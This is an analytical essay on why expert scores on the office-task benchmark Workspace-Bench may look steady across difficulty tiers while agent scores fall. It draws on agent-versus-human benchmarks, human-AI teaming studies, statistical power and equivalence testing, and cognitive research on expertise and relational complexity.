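A reference output shows only that one person who knew the task well could do it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents and people to reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. Every task was possible, because the original researchers had already obtained those results. Yet on three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning earned only 41.4% of the credit after 48 hours of work. Selection may have raised the experts' scores in Workspace-Bench, but it is a poor explanation for a flat score across tiers. The developers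 could check by reporting how many draft tasks they dropped from each tier, and why.

### More hours instead of more errors

Without a time limit, experts can spend longer on complex tasks instead of making more mistakes. Suppose that after an hour of work, an expert fails 40% of the rubrics on an easy task and 80% on a hard one. Each further hour halves the failures, and the expert stops when 20% of the rubrics still fail. The easy task takes two hours and the hard one takes three, and the expert scores 80% on both. With a two-hour limit, the expert would score only 60% on the hard task.

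If this happened in Workspace-Bench, the experts' hours should rise from Easy to Hard while their scores stay level. GAIA shows a similar pattern, where people took 2.6 times as long on the hardest questions and scored only a few points lower.

Tests that score people and agents at several points in time show how much the time limit matters. *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) gave both groups the same open-ended machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

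PaperBench found a similar crossover. Eight people attempted four papers, with three attempts at each, and the researchers assigned participants to the papers those participants felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks, and after the first week only the best attempt at each paper continued. The researchers tracked the hours and graded snapshots of the work. OpenAI's o1, which ran for 36 hours, led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, o1 scored 26.6%.

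This comparison favours people in some ways. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over three runs, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. In the basic harness, most models often stopped early, stating that they had finished or were stuck. A version that prevented o1 from stopping early and told it to work in small steps raised its overall score across all 20 papers from 13.2% to 24.4%.

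Newer agents make better use of extra time, but not reliably:

- *AREX-2* (2026) reports on an agent that kept improving for five hours on coding problems, from 54.4 points after one hour to 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. Two DeepSeek models stopped improving after two to three hours.
- In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write data for improving AI models, raising one agent's limit from 45 minutes to three hours lifted its score from 0.18 to 0.54.
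- In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a second six hours raised the average score of 101 runs on a machine-learning task only from 52.0 to 52.7. Running two separate agents for six hours each and keeping the better result gave 57.6 for the same total hours.
- The research agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) left most of their time and computing budgets unused. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Another rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed course again, with 110 hours left.

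Kinniment and colleagues report that AI is rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research, so the points at which people overtook agents in 2024 and 2025 have probably moved.

An expert who takes three times as long to reach the same standard has maintained quality but become less productive. Whether that counts as holding steady depends on the reader's purpose. The extra time matters less for an annual budget, where a mistake is expensive, than for a consultancy that charges by the hour. Without the experts' working times, nobody can tell whether they slowed down on Workspace-Bench.

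### Experts with AI tools

The Workspace-Bench experts could use agents, so their score measures how well experts and agents work together. This could have kept the score flat across difficulty levels in two ways. The agents might have helped most on Hard tasks, for instance by searching through thousands of files. Or the experts might have corrected the agents' mistakes at every difficulty level until they were satisfied with the work.

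*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The averages hide a reversal. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, shows both outcomes:

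| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the overall result in Workspace-Bench, where experts with agents did better than any agent alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents carry out a similar review of experiments with generative AI, covering 420 papers. The results were much the same. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

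In both reviews, people gained more from AI when the AI was better at the task than they were. If that also holds across difficulty tiers, AI help should have raised the experts' scores more on Easy tasks, where agents do relatively well, than on Hard ones. The experts' scores would then have dropped more from Easy to Hard than they would have without AI, so experts working alone would look even steadier. But both reviews compare different experiments, and in the older one about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. Neither review shows what happens when the same expert uses an agent on increasingly complex office work.

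An experiment with management consultants comes closer to a multi-file task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. About half received a spreadsheet of financial data on a clothing company's three brands, along with interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a note to the chief executive on which brand to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers and the firm had designed the task so that consultants would do well and AI would struggle.

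| | Correct answer | Average time | Coherence of the note (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and guidance on using it | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI worked faster but were wrong more often. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 got the numbers right but missed the insight in the interviews, and consultants tended to trust its conclusion. Even the wrong answers read better with AI help, so a grader who judged only how convincing the notes were would have ranked the three groups in the reverse order of their accuracy. This is less of a problem for Workspace-Bench because many of its rubrics check specific facts and values.

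The other half of the consultants worked on ideas for a new shoe, a task the researchers had chosen because AI was good at it. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and got higher ratings from graders. So AI help can raise or lower experts' success on harder tasks relative to easier ones, depending on whether the harder tasks are also the ones AI gets wrong. Current agents are much better than GPT-4 was in 2023 and might well notice the clue in the interviews. An aided baseline therefore depends on the AI tools people had at the time.

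There are still good reasons to test people and AI together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests "centaur evaluations" and argue that they are more realistic and can directly measure whether an AI system is helpful and understandable. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that tests influence what developers build, and that developers who compete only to beat people have little reason to build systems that ask useful questions or admit uncertainty. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate when working alone could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

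Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing AI alone for basic screening, then with simulated users, and with real participants only when a system is close to release. They also accept that tests of AI alone remain necessary, because those tests measure something different.

An aided baseline is useful to a manager deciding whether to give a task to an agent alone or to an expert, but it is a poor way to find out whether experts have an ability that agents lack. To test that, researchers need to compare experts alone, agents alone, and experts with agents on the same tasks. Workspace-Bench has only the last two groups.

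### Tiers that are hard only for agents

Expert scores would also stay flat if the Hard tasks were no harder for people than the Easy ones. Workspace-Bench counts a task as Hard if it requires connecting different formats and tracing versions. A person can look at a chart on a slide and recognise the spreadsheet column behind it, while an agent may have to convert the slide to text first and lose the chart. The format makes such a task harder for the agent but not for the person.

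The annotators labelled the tasks by skill instead of by agents' results, which rules out the circular labelling in LongBench v2. But this doesn't guarantee that the tiers are equally meaningful for people and agents. In UI-CUBE, the designers also set the tiers in advance, by type of task, and people's success fell by 37 points. Labels set in advance can therefore identify tasks that people find hard, but we need to check the data to see whether these labels did.

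The difficulty labels don't follow task size very closely. Of the five Hard tasks that Tang and colleagues describe in detail, two need only four files, slightly fewer than the test's average of 4.7. Requiring one of the two defining skills doesn't always make a task Hard either. Of the 388 tasks, 140 require understanding different formats, but only about 128 are Hard, so at least a dozen of those 140 must be Easy or Medium, perhaps because a Hard task needs both skills.

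Records of the experts' hours would also help explain a flat score. If the experts spent longer on Hard tasks and scored the same, the tasks were harder for them and they made up for it with time. If their hours and scores were both the same across tiers, the tiers probably don't measure anything that experts find difficult.

### Too few tasks to see a decline

The experts attempted only about 14 Easy tasks and 33 Hard ones, so the particular tasks chosen can shift the averages a lot.

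Suppose the experts' scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. This is an assumption, since the experts' scores on single tasks are unpublished, but it is not extreme. On the five Hard tasks set out in the paper, the scores of GPT-5.4 in Hermes have a standard deviation of about 35 points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the Easy and Hard averages is then

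1.96 × 25 × √(1/14 + 1/33) ≈ 16 points

That is about as large as the agents' average fall of 16 to 19 points. If experts truly lost 16 points from Easy to Hard, a study of this size would find a statistically significant decline only about half the time. If they lost 8 points, it would do so about one time in six.

The agents' decline has the same problem, because every agent attempted the same 14 or so Easy tasks. Averaging over many pairings of model and harness removes much of the luck in individual runs, but not the luck in which tasks the team picked. If averaging reduces the standard deviation to 15 points, the margin is about 9 points, so the agents' decline would still stand out. The experts have only one line, so a decline half as large as the agents' could easily go undetected.

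"No significant decline" is a much weaker finding than "no decline". A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true decline were zero. If the data would not be surprising, the true decline may be zero, or the study may be too small to detect a real decline. Suppose the experts had scored eight points lower on Hard tasks, with a margin of error of 16 points. The plausible range would run from a loss of 24 points to a gain of eight. The decline would not be significant because that range includes zero, but the range also includes a decline larger than the agents'.

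Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that scores are stable. They first decide how small a change would be too small to matter, for example five points in either direction. They conclude that scores are stable only if the whole confidence interval for the change, usually a 90% interval, lies inside those limits. Assuming a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval for 14 Easy and 33 Hard tasks extends about 13 points on each side, so the experts could not have passed this test even with identical averages on both tiers. Researchers would need at least 135 tasks per tier to have any chance of passing, and more than 400 per tier for an 80% chance when there is truly no decline. The full Workspace-Bench has only about 54 Easy tasks.

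### Points and odds

The same increase in difficulty can lower a high score by fewer points than a middle-range one. Suppose a harder tier halves everyone's odds of success. For someone who succeeds 95% of the time, the odds fall from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, which lowers their success rate by about 5 points, to about 90%. For someone who succeeds half the time, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to 0.5 to 1, which lowers their success rate by about 17 points, to about 33%.

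Scores close to 100% can hide a decline, as in GAIA, where people's scores fell by less than seven points but their odds of success more than halved. This explains little about Workspace-Bench. The agents' odds roughly halved from Easy to Hard, with slight variation between sets of results. The same loss would take experts from 80.7% to between 66% and 69%, a drop of 12 to 15 points. Experts are not close enough to 100% for the scale to hide a decline of that size. But the small sample could still hide a 12-point drop, which is within the 16-point margin of error.

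### A test that could settle it

A proper analysis would use the score on every task and estimate the experts' decline and the agents' decline in one model:

log-odds of success = a + b(complexity) + c(agent) + d(agent × complexity)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so equal changes on this scale multiply the odds by equal amounts. "Agent" is 1 for an agent and 0 for a person. The terms have these meanings:

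- a is the experts' log-odds on the simplest tasks
- b is how much the experts' log-odds change with each step in complexity
- c is the gap between agents and experts on the simplest tasks
- d is how much more, or less, the agents' log-odds change with each step

Expert success holds steady as complexity rises if b is close to zero, and agents decline faster than experts if d is negative. If both are negative, experts also decline, but more slowly than agents. If b is negative and d is zero, complexity reduces the odds of success by the same factor for experts and agents.

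The published results aren't enough to distinguish these cases. In the version of the paper where the agents' average falls from 51.4% to 35.7%, their log-odds fall by about 0.32 per tier, with the tiers numbered 0, 1 and 2. A steady decline at that rate would put their Medium score at about 43%, slightly below the published 46.0%. The table shows two possibilities for the experts, both averaging 80.7% with the test's mix of tasks.

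| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, published averages | 51.4% | 46.0% | 35.7% |
| Experts, if b is zero | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Experts, if they decline at the agents' rate (d is zero) | 86.1% | 81.8% | 76.6% |

The bottom row shows a decline of only about ten points, yet it supports the opposite conclusion, that complexity hurts experts as much as agents. With 14 Easy tasks, a decline that small would probably not be statistically significant.

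The equivalence test should apply to b. For experts who score about 81% on Easy tasks, keeping b between −0.15 and 0.15 would limit the change from Easy to Hard to about five percentage points. The model should measure complexity by features of the tasks, such as the number of links between files, rather than by tiers whose spacing is uncertain. It also has to account for differences in difficulty between equally complex tasks and in skill between people, because rubrics from one task tend to pass or fail together. It would need separate terms for unaided experts, and a second analysis should use hours worked as the outcome.

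These problems weaken the inference that complexity doesn't affect experts, but they don't show that experts decline. Tang and colleagues had the experts' scores for each tier when they described them as stable, and would hardly have called a drop of 16 points or more stable. Selection and the percentage scale explain little in this test, and AI help may have made the experts' line steeper. People's scores in WorkArena++ stayed flat without AI help. The consultants without AI also scored 84.5% on a task that required connecting two kinds of source, though one task can't show whether scores change with complexity.

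Time, labels and sample size are harder to dismiss as explanations. The first two would be easier to assess if Tang and colleagues published, for each task, the experts' score, the hours the experts spent and the number of links in the dependency graph. Sample size would still be a problem, because even if experts attempted all 388 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between Easy and Hard would be about eight points.

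## How might experts keep track of relations among many sources?

Tang and colleagues' explanation, that experts can see how dissimilar files relate, could be right even if the experts' score is less steady than it looks. Psychological experiments support part of this explanation. In their own field, experts notice relations that beginners miss and remember far more of what they see. But people can consider only about four interacting variables at once, and this limit also held for academics who were familiar with the material. Experts can get around it by treating several facts as one or by considering relations one at a time, though this has drawbacks.

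### Five files and a changed definition

Suppose a sales manager asks whether the company reached its target for active customers at the end of June. The folder contains a spreadsheet with the date of each customer's last order, three versions of a report that sets the target, and an April email from the finance director. The email redefines an active customer as one who has ordered within the last six months, instead of the last twelve. In the spreadsheet, 1,050 customers ordered within twelve months, 880 of them within six.

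The target is 1,100 in the report's January version, 1,040 in March and 850 in May. The May target uses the new definition, but the report doesn't mention the change.

| | January target (1,100) | March target (1,040) | May target (850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition: 1,050 active customers | 50 short | 10 over | 200 over |
| New definition: 880 active customers | 220 short | 160 short | 30 over |

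The company beat its target by 30. A worker who picks the newest report but overlooks the email will put the figure at 200, and nothing in the spreadsheet or the report will look wrong.

### Sorting problems by principle

Experts may see relations because they organise their knowledge around principles instead of appearances. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Participants could not use pencil and paper, so they had to judge each problem without working it out.

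The undergraduates grouped the problems by the objects in them. All eight put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two problems about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight PhD students paired two problems that look nothing alike but both depend on the conservation of energy. The two groups made almost the same number of categories (8.4 and 8.6 on average), but they shared only five of the 20 recurring categories.

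For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 20 problems that paired the same objects with different physical laws. One novice sorted them entirely by appearance. He labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because they mention energy, although both depend on the conservation of momentum. A physics professor, who had spent considerable time working out how to solve the problems beforehand, matched the researchers' classification on all but one. A graduate student, despite advanced training, differed from the researchers on four.

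In the sales example, a novice might match files by the phrase "active customers" and compare the count with whichever target turns up first. An expert would apply the principle that a count and a target are comparable only if they use the same definition. Under that principle, the email affects both the spreadsheet and the report, even if it mentions neither.

The physics experts relied on much the same words as novices but inferred more from them. Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the novices also circled nearly all of those. When two physicists explained their choice of method, they cited what Chi and colleagues call second-order features, such as "no external forces", which a reader often has to work out from the problem's wording. Two novices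 almost never mentioned such features.

In one problem, a block falls onto a spring, and the solver must find how far the spring compresses. A novice set the formula for the block's weight equal to the formula for the spring's force. Both formulas are correct, but the forces balance at the point where the block would eventually settle, and a falling block is still moving when it first gets there. An expert set the block's energy before the fall equal to the energy stored in the spring at maximum compression. If a 10-newton block fell one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's method would give a compression of 1 centimetre and the expert's about 15. The novice had read every part of the problem correctly but combined the parts wrongly, much like the worker who overlooks the email.

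If office experts work like this, their success should hold steady on harder multi-file tasks as long as a principle they know connects the files, though they might work more slowly. The PhD students took 45 seconds per problem on the first sort, compared with 30 for the undergraduates, perhaps because finding the principle takes more thought than noticing the objects.

These groups were small, and the contrast may depend on which beginners take part. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and their results differed from the 1981 findings.

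### Remembering by pattern

Experts also remember more from a short look when the material makes sense to them. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. On boards from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four.

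The researchers explained the difference by chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as one unit. Short-term memory holds only about five chunks, but a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each can remember 20 or more pieces. The player keeps a label for each chunk in short-term memory and uses it to retrieve the details from long-term memory. Players tended to put pieces down in quick bursts, and Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks.

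When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Many textbooks slightly overstated this result by concluding that expert memory is no better than anyone else's for meaningless material. Gobet and Simon (1996) compared 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* and found that the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest group in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in 500 tries. The exception was the 1973 experiment, in which the master placed two pieces correctly and the beginner placed three.

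Chess players rated 400 points higher recall only about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a real one. By that measure, familiar arrangements account for roughly four-fifths of the experts' advantage. Gobet and Simon attribute most of the remainder to pattern recognition too, since a player who knows a huge number of patterns will find a few of them by chance even on a random board. In their simulations, recall of random boards improved as the program learned more chunks.

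An experienced sales analyst might recognise a pattern in the three reports where a novice sees only three different numbers. A target that drops by 18% between March and May, with no sign that business is getting worse, suggests that someone has redefined the measure.

If chunking explains the experts' score in Workspace-Bench, adding files should barely lower it as long as the files form familiar patterns, but unusual combinations should remove most of the experts' advantage. The chess master complained that he couldn't get a sense of positions that looked "unreasonable" or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, compared with 62% on the earlier ones. The beginner also improved, from 18% to 33%. An expert could have similar trouble with a folder in which only half the files have been updated.

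Unlike players in the chess task, office workers can reopen a file at any time and don't need to memorise it in five seconds. Chunks are therefore more likely to help office experts notice something odd than remember what a file contains.

### Keeping information within reach

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep active while thinking, and a task that takes hours involves far more. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that skilled people get around this limit by using long-term memory as an extension of working memory (reviewed in Delaney, 2018). In their theory, skilled people store new facts as part of what they already know and can recall them quickly from a cue, such as a familiar term.

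In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson distinguish short-term working memory, which has a limited capacity, from long-term working memory, which experts have in their own field. An adult reading an ordinary story is an expert in this sense, because long practice has made both the language and the subject familiar.

Researchers can test the theory by interrupting readers. If readers kept everything in short-term memory, an unrelated sentence in the middle of a text should make them forget much of what they had read. In experiments with familiar texts, an interruption after each sentence slowed reading by only about 0.4 seconds per sentence. With difficult, unfamiliar texts, interruptions mid-sentence added 1.3 seconds if people had to read another sentence and 1.8 seconds if they had to do arithmetic. The comparison isn't entirely fair,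 because stopping mid-sentence is probably more disruptive whatever the text. Still, the small delay on familiar texts suggests that readers had stored the earlier sentences in something more durable than short-term memory.

Suppose a worker reads an email from the finance director with a new definition of "active customers", and then the phone rings. An expert has already connected the definition to everything that depends on it, so seeing the phrase in the May report an hour later brings the definition to mind. A novice may have stored the email as one message among many, and has to remember that it exists and look for it again.

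More files should therefore reduce experts' performance only slightly in their own field, where each new fact has an obvious place. Outside it, they should be nearly as limited as novices. It is hard to test the theory more precisely than this. Delaney sees shortcomings in both this theory and its main rival, template theory, which proposes that experts have ready-made outlines with slots they can fill quickly. A sales analyst's outline for a quarterly target might have slots for the figure, the date and the definition, and the analyst would search for the definition if its slot were empty. Delaney calls for models of long-term working memory that make adequate predictions, so that researchers can compare them with those of template theory.

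### Reading one document against another

When files disagree, remembering what each one contains isn't enough. The worker in the sales example has three targets and two definitions, and needs to know which still apply. According to the documents model, a theory of reading, people who use several texts well form a mental picture of the situation the texts describe, and also remember the individual texts and how they relate to each other.

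For the sales question, the worker would need to remember:

- **The situation:** the target is 850, and customers count as active if they have ordered within six months.
- **The documents:** the finance director sent the email in April, and the latest version of the report dates from May.
- **The links between documents:** the May report replaces the earlier versions, and the email changes how to count customers in the spreadsheet.

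A worker who remembered only the figures, and not how the sources were related, could not tell which figures were out of date. These relations resemble the links that Tang and colleagues' annotators drew in their dependency graphs, except that a reader can also remember what kind of relation each link is. The worker can ignore an old file if a newer one replaces it, but if a source redefines what to count, the worker still uses the spreadsheet and counts differently.

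In *Historical Problem Solving*, the best-known experiment on how experts relate many sources, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high-school seniors to think aloud as they examined texts and pictures of the Battle of Lexington, the first battle of the American Revolutionary War. The historians kept doubting and qualifying their interpretations, while the students quickly settled on one and rarely reconsidered it.

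Knowledge of the period is unlikely to be the whole reason, since according to Wineburg only four of the eight historians considered themselves specialists in American history. Historians of any period learn to ask who wrote a document, when and why, and to check it against other documents. Those habits can help even when the subject is new to the historian.

If office experts have similar habits, their advantage should depend more on how many files conflict than on how many there are. Twenty reports that agree need little checking, but relying on one outdated report can make the answer wrong. The experiment does not show that these habits lead to correct answers, however, because historians often disagree about what happened and there is no answer key. It also compares adults with years of training to teenagers, who differ from them in many other ways.

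Checking sources also changes what a person looks for next. Research on sensemaking, the process of building an explanation from scattered information, often describes the work of intelligence analysts as two connected loops. In the first, the analyst searches for material, filters it and extracts the useful parts. In the second, the analyst fits those parts into an explanation and tests it. An analyst who finds a gap or contradiction returns to the first loop with a more specific question.

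The sales question could go through both loops. An expert who first gets the wrong answer, "200 over", might find it suspiciously good, wonder why the May target is so low, search the inbox for an explanation and correct the mistake. A novice who gets the same answer has no reason to doubt it and stops. Such corrections could help people on long tasks, though METR's data don't show whether people recover from errors on those tasks more often than agents do. They would also make harder tasks take longer, because each contradiction starts another search.

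### How many variables can people consider together?

These theories all suggest that experts can cope with many sources, but Graeme Halford's research points to a limit that remains. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue that people are strained by the number of interacting variables they have to consider together in one mental step. They call this number relational complexity.

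A puzzle from earlier research shows how quickly relations become hard to track. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Everyone knows the days of the week, but the puzzle is surprisingly annoying because none of its parts means much without the others. It gets easier once the solver finds an order to work in. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

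Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity by its most demanding step rather than by its number of steps, assuming that people use the least demanding method available to them. Counting the peas in a box has low complexity by this definition because each step is easy, even though there are many.

*How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain, tested the limit with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, a discount might raise sales more in summer than in winter, which is a two-way interaction between discount and season. If that seasonal difference is larger in cities than in villages, the interaction is three-way. The researchers chose interactions because people can't interpret the variables in them separately.

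*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) describes a study in which thirty academics looked at graphs of interactions among two to five fictitious variables and completed sentences about what the graphs showed. The academics were used to interpreting this kind of data, but the unfamiliar variables made it harder for them to rely on chunks they already knew.

Participants became less confident as the interactions grew more complex. They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. One participant complained, "I kept losing information." Another, quoted in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), said of the four-way interactions that "everything fell apart and I had to go back".

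The exact limit depends on which variables are counted. The 2005 experiment counted only the variables that affect the outcome, while the 1998 article also counted the outcome, so a three-way interaction has four variables by its count. The article describes an earlier survey in which 30 academics and graduate students named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten chose two-way interactions, 14 three-way and six four-way. Halford and colleagues therefore describe a soft limit of about four variables and attribute the variation in survey answers partly to imprecise measurement.

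Adding one variable increases the load sharply because the new variable can interact with all the others. Four interacting variables form six pairs, while two separate two-variable relations contain only two pairs in total. If each variable has three possible values, the four interacting variables have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, compared with 9 + 9 = 18 for the two separate relations.

Halford and colleagues also built a neural network model that could explain the limit. If n units represent each variable, the model needs about

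n^(k+1)

units to connect k variables. With ten units for each variable, it needs 10,000 for three variables and 100,000 for four. Other networks connect variables in different ways, with different costs, so this is one possible explanation for the human limit and doesn't prove that the brain works like this.

Given this limit, experts should do worse on Workspace-Bench when a task's most demanding step involves more interacting variables, but not simply because the task has more files. If the Hard tasks have more files and more steps but no step with more interacting variables, Halford's theory predicts a flat score, which would show little about whether experts can cope with complexity.

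### Treating several facts as one

Halford and colleagues acknowledge that experts handle complex subjects every day, and describe two ways people stay within the limit. The first is conceptual chunking, which turns several related variables into one. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a driver can read it from a dial as a single number. A physicist can then combine velocity with time to get acceleration, treat acceleration as a single variable and combine it with mass to get force, with no step involving more than about four variables.

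But the person temporarily can't see the relations inside the chunk. A driver who knows only the speed on the dial can't tell how it would change if the same journey took longer. To work that out, the driver has to consider distance and time again.

In the sales example, "active customers" is a chunk. An analyst who has reported the figure every quarter for ten years probably thinks of it as one number, not as a count that depends on a list of orders, a date and a cut-off. This usually saves effort, but the finance director's email changes the cut-off, and the analyst has to recall what the number depends on to see that it is out of date. A newcomer who has just learned the definition may be more likely to check.

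Experience can therefore cause mistakes as well as prevent them, and people's preference for simple methods adds to the risk. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to planning tasks, describes a principle of cognitive economy: people use the least complex representation that the task allows. "The newest version is the right one" is a good rule in most folders, so an expert may rely on it until they notice an error. An analyst who was expecting a good quarter might not see "200 over" as an error.

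### Taking relations in turn

The second method is segmentation, which means breaking a task into steps and doing them one after another. The sales question breaks down well:

1. The date of the question and the email give the definition: an order within six months.
2. The definition and the dates of the reports give the target: 850.
3. The definition and the spreadsheet give the count: 880.
4. The count and the target give the answer: 30 over.

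Each step involves only a few variables, and the worker can write down each result before moving on, so five files put no more strain on working memory than two would.

Finding the steps is the hard part. Halford and colleagues point out that people can't plan a sequence by themselves unless they can represent how the parts of the task relate. An expert's knowledge of principles would help most here. Someone who has compared figures with restated targets before knows to settle the definition first, while a novice who starts by counting customers has no reason to look for one. The novice would probably succeed with a checklist, so the expert's advantage on this task is more in making the plan than in carrying it out.

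People also stay accurate when a task lets them take relations one at a time. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 220 college students problems such as "B is less than G, G is greater than K, B is less than K" and asked for the letters in descending order. The students had no time limit but could not take notes. They scored 9.66 out of 10 on problems with three letters and 9.52 on problems with four.

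The decline was statistically significant but only 1.4 percentage points, although the error rate rose from 3.4% to 4.8%. With statistical interactions, by contrast, academics who were used to the material eventually scored no better than chance. A likely reason for the difference is that the students could place one letter at a time, while the academics had to consider every variable at once.

An experiment with young children, described by Halford and colleagues, supports this explanation. The children learned rules such as "red above green" and "green above blue". They found it easier to build a tower that followed the rules than to predict whether red or blue would be higher. To build it, they could put green on blue and then red on green, but to predict, they had to combine both rules in their heads. When the experimenters varied how many relations the children had to consider in one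 decision, this explained most of the difference in their success. Whether the children built or predicted made no significant further difference.

A folder of files is more like the building task, because a worker can open two files side by side, write down the result and then open the next. Expert scores could plausibly stay flat for this reason, even if experts have no unusual ability to hold relations in mind. This method takes time, and it works only if the task can be split up.

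### When the variables truly interact

Halford and colleagues give a test for whether a relation can be split. The idea is to divide it into simpler relations, put them back together and check that the result is the same as the original. Suppose two offices define active customers as follows:

| Office | Report | An active customer has ordered within |
|---|---|---|
| North | Monthly | 12 months |
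| North | Quarterly | 6 months |
| South | Quarterly | 6 months |

Here the type of report determines the definition, so a worker can remember which offices write which reports separately from which definition each report uses. Combining the two lists gives exactly the original three rows.

Now suppose the South office keeps the 12-month definition in its quarterly report. The list of reports and definitions would show both definitions for quarterly reports. Recombining the lists would produce false rows, including a quarterly report from the North office with a 12-month definition. Splitting the table any other way also produces false rows, so the worker has to consider the office, the report and the definition together.

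Three variables are manageable. If the definition also depended on the type of customer and the product, there would be five, more than the soft limit of about four. The number of files might not change, since one sentence in the email could add both conditions.

An expert who meets such a rule can still write out every combination and check each one. Four conditions with two options each make 16 combinations, and each additional two-option condition doubles the number. The expert might stay accurate but take much longer.

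People are more likely to simplify under pressure. In the University of Queensland release, Halford warns that an overloaded worker may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision. Halford and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has three variables but analyses them two at a time. Most of the findings will be correct, but the researcher will miss anything that depends on all three.

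An expert who simplifies a task could still score well on a test that gives partial credit. If only two of a task's 20 rubrics depend on the full interaction among the files, the expert could satisfy the other 18 and score 90%, although the conclusion might be wrong. The rubric pass rate could therefore stay almost flat as experts fail the most complex part of more tasks. To check for this, testers could mark the rubrics that depend on several files at once and report the experts' score on those separately.

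### Where the predictions differ

All of these explanations are consistent with experts doing well in their own field when they have plenty of time, but they predict different results when the field is unfamiliar or time is short.

| Possible source of the experts' advantage | Outside their field | With little time | In an unfamiliar folder system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of principles | Mostly lost | Reduced, because finding the principle takes time | Mostly kept |
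| Familiar patterns | Mostly lost | Mostly kept, because recognition takes seconds | Reduced if the layout hides the patterns |
| Long-term working memory | Mostly lost | Mostly kept | Reduced until the layout becomes familiar |
| Habit of checking sources | Partly kept | Reduced, because people may skip the checks | Kept if authors and dates are visible |
| Taking relations in turn | Reduced, because planning is harder | Sharply reduced on complex tasks | Kept once the worker finds the files |

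The evidence is strongest that experts lose their advantage when familiar patterns are missing, because experiments with random chess boards measured how much of it disappears. The evidence that time pressure has the same effect is weaker. Chess masters need only five seconds to take in a position, but the physics experts needed more time than novices to sort problems. An office expert probably recognises a suspicious target quickly, then slowly works out why it changed.

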